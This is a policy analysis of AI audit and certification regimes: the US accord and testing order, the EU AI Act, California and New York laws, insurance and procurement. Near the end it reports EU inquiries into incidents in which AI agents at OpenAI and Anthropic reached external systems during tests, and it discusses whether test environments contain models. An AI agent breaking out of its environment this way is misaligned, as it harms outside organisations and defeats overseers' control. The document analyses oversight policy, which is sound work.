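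The supply of auditors also limits how many companies could be certified regularly. If a yearly audit takes ten people six months, auditing ten leading developers would take 50 person-years, which a field of a few hundred specialists could perhaps manage. Auditing 500 companies would take 2,500 person-years, far more than the field could supply.

The argument therefore supports a narrow requirement much better than a broad one. A narrow requirement would have the largest developers certify that their model weights are protected against theft. Outsiders stand to lose most from such theft, assessors have something definite to check, and there are few enough of these companies to audit properly. A compulsory certificate of general trustworthiness for every business that uses AI would face all of the objections.

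### Who is covered so far

No government yet requires what the argument recommends, but several arrangements contain parts of it.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | What somebody checks | How often | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether a company's own controls work as intended | Not fixed | No penalty in the accord |
| US testing framework | Developers of the most capable models, if they agree | How well a model can hack | Before a release | The government cannot block the release |
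| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses | Accuracy, security, human oversight and other requirements | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Fines or removal from the market |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Providers of those models | Risk assessment, adversarial testing and security | A continuing duty | Orders, market restrictions or fines |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Whether the company follows its published safety framework | The company reviews the framework yearly | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
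| Insurance and procurement | Companies that want cover or a contract | Whatever the insurer or buyer asks for | Often at renewal | Dearer cover or a lost contract |

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which run some of the world's largest AI data centres, are not among them.

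Under the two-page accord, each company puts in place internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

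The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as intended. A SOC 2 auditor has a similar problem, but at least works from published criteria. The controls concern dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems. The four layers do not mention theft of model weights. A company could therefore meet the accord's stated terms without letting an auditor inspect its data centre.

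The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, describes the deadlines from a 3 December meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

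The auditor is due a month before the standards. It may help write them, which would probably improve them, but it would then be judging its own work. Its job has also become vaguer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading a weekly summary to running tests.

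Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The four layers and the new dates also do not specify how much the auditor may see, who pays, how often the auditor returns, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report, so a single secret audit would satisfy them.

There is also no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force used sterner language in October, when it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A public promise has some legal weight in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about their security, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But such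 actions would punish a company for falsely claiming to have an auditor, and would do little about a superficial audit.

The dates are still an improvement on a general pledge, because in January 2027 anyone can ask six companies to name their auditors. The accord also leaves room for Congress to turn the measures into law later, which would be easier if legislators could see how the first audits went.

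### Government tests before release

The second American arrangement is a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, set up by an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PPC Land notes that Trump had begun his term 17 months earlier by revoking President Biden's order, which placed requirements on developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its deadline in early August and was discussing the next steps.

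The tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The order had wider aims, including protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The tests are indirectly relevant to that aim because they show what a thief would gain from the model's weights, and therefore how well the developer should guard them. They don't measure whether the developer guards them that well.

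It is also hard to say what failing would mean. A high score shows that a model is dangerous, but also that it would be useful to companies that want to find their own flaws. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials could warn a developer, restrict their own purchases or brief the operators of power stations, but the developer would decide whether to launch.

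Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step. Their support matters because the tests can't take place without them, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a bad result or keep taking part, since Anthropic turned down a British pre-release test in September. A 30-day review would also take up most of the time between releases for a developer that releases a model every 42 days, so a company racing its competitors would be tempted to skip it.

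### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires something close to certification for high-risk systems. Before selling a system for one of the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

For most of these uses, however, providers assess their own systems. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. Its certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. The vendor would have to assess the hospital's model if it sorted emergency patients, but the high-risk rules might not apply if it only summarised letters.

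These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to move them to December 2027 for most of the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Legislators had set a date for the requirements before anyone had agreed on how to check compliance, which is the practical difficulty with the third premise.

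The Act also covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Few other laws place the model and the data centre under the same duty.

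The law doesn't require a certificate. Most leading developers use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply, though Meta refused to sign it. Under the code, a developer must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including its own staff and outsiders who don't work for a state. It should also bring in independent evaluators unless it searches for qualified ones and finds none. This exception is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer that doesn't want to be evaluated has no reason to search hard.

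The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. A fine of that size is enough to change the calculation in the example of the $3 million audit programme. But the Commission investigates when it suspects a problem, so a company that gives it no cause for suspicion may go years without an outside check.

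### American states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but the legislature removed that requirement.

SB 53 applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and how much it uses outside assessors. A company that uses none can say so and still comply. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies this large, so the law probably works more through publicity than through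 fines.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but it does not require audits.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, would instead have rewarded certification. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. This protection would give companies a strong reason to apply, but it would also weaken the liability that makes them careful. Because the private certifiers would compete for these companies' business, a state that tried this would need to check the certifiers often and withdraw approval from lenient ones, as the experience of the TRUSTe seal suggests.

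State laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal proposal to override them. The White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026. If a federal law replaced the state laws without requiring audits, the United States would have only the accord.

### Insurers and large buyers

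Without a new law, insurers can ask for a fresh audit at each policy renewal, usually every year, and charge less for good security. The lower price would give companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

The obstacle is that many AI losses may occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will usually pay between 80 and 120 a year and can set its price accordingly. But if all the hospitals use the same model, one flaw could affect them all. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all the hospitals claim together, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion if they did.

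Insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This would at least require an insurer to price the risk. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the insurance start-up behind AIUC-1, and the start-up would gain from this requirement.

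They also recommend requiring audits in public contracts, with the strictest terms for health and defence. The most useful precedent comes from the Pentagon, whose suppliers promised for years to follow security rules based on NIST's. Its inspector general found that many did not. The Pentagon then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Many suppliers that handle sensitive information will need an outside assessment every three years and must confirm each year that they still comply.

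The Pentagon expected close to 80,000 companies to need such an assessment. In late 2025 fewer than 100 firms were approved to do one, so each would have had to assess more than 800 companies. The Pentagon sensibly phased the requirement in over three years, but this case shows how easily a buyer can require more certificates than assessors can honestly issue.

A single hospital has little bargaining power over a frontier developer, but a national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals has much more and could ask for a red-team report along with the certificate. Purchasing rules still have no effect on a model that the developer keeps for its own use, because no customer can refuse to buy it. Developers may keep their most capable models in-house for months, and a state would probably prefer to steal those models.

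### Does the duty begin before release?

The EU's first inquiries under its new powers concern the AI agents that reached external systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers such cases.

By then both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says formal investigations could open in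 December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

Read narrowly, the Act gives the Commission no case, because it exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers made this point as soon as the requests became public. There is also a practical argument for the exemption. Developers test dangerous behaviour to find it before customers do, and the two developers involved disclosed what went wrong. If a failed test can cost 3 per cent of turnover, companies may run fewer tests or describe them less candidly.

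On the broad reading, the exemption protects the experiment but doesn't excuse the provider from managing its risks. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this reading. It requires providers to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of their models as well as from their sale or use, and the word "development" would add little if the duty began at launch. The Act's preamble also calls for cybersecurity protection throughout a model's life.

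Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which model was running. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large training run as the same model, before and after release. The exemption is therefore a poor defence if an agent in these tests ran on a version of a model already sold in the EU, because the provider's duties had already begun, and a much better one if the model came from a new training run. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and either company could challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, so a final answer may take years.

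Of the duties the Commission could also apply, the duty to assess and reduce risks fits the facts better than the one on cybersecurity, because other organisations needed protection from the model and the cybersecurity duty is mainly about protecting a model from intruders. The two duties partly overlap, since an environment that lets an agent reach the internet may also let the model's weights leak.

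The narrow reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, and companies that face large fines are entitled to clear rules, but the broad reading better fits the law's purpose. Under the narrow reading, a developer could spend months testing a finished model from a new training run with no duty under the Act to guard its weights, even though they would be most valuable to a thief then. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly mentioning unreleased weights. A certifier can avoid it without waiting for the court to rule, by stating whether the certificate covers the test environments and the models inside them.
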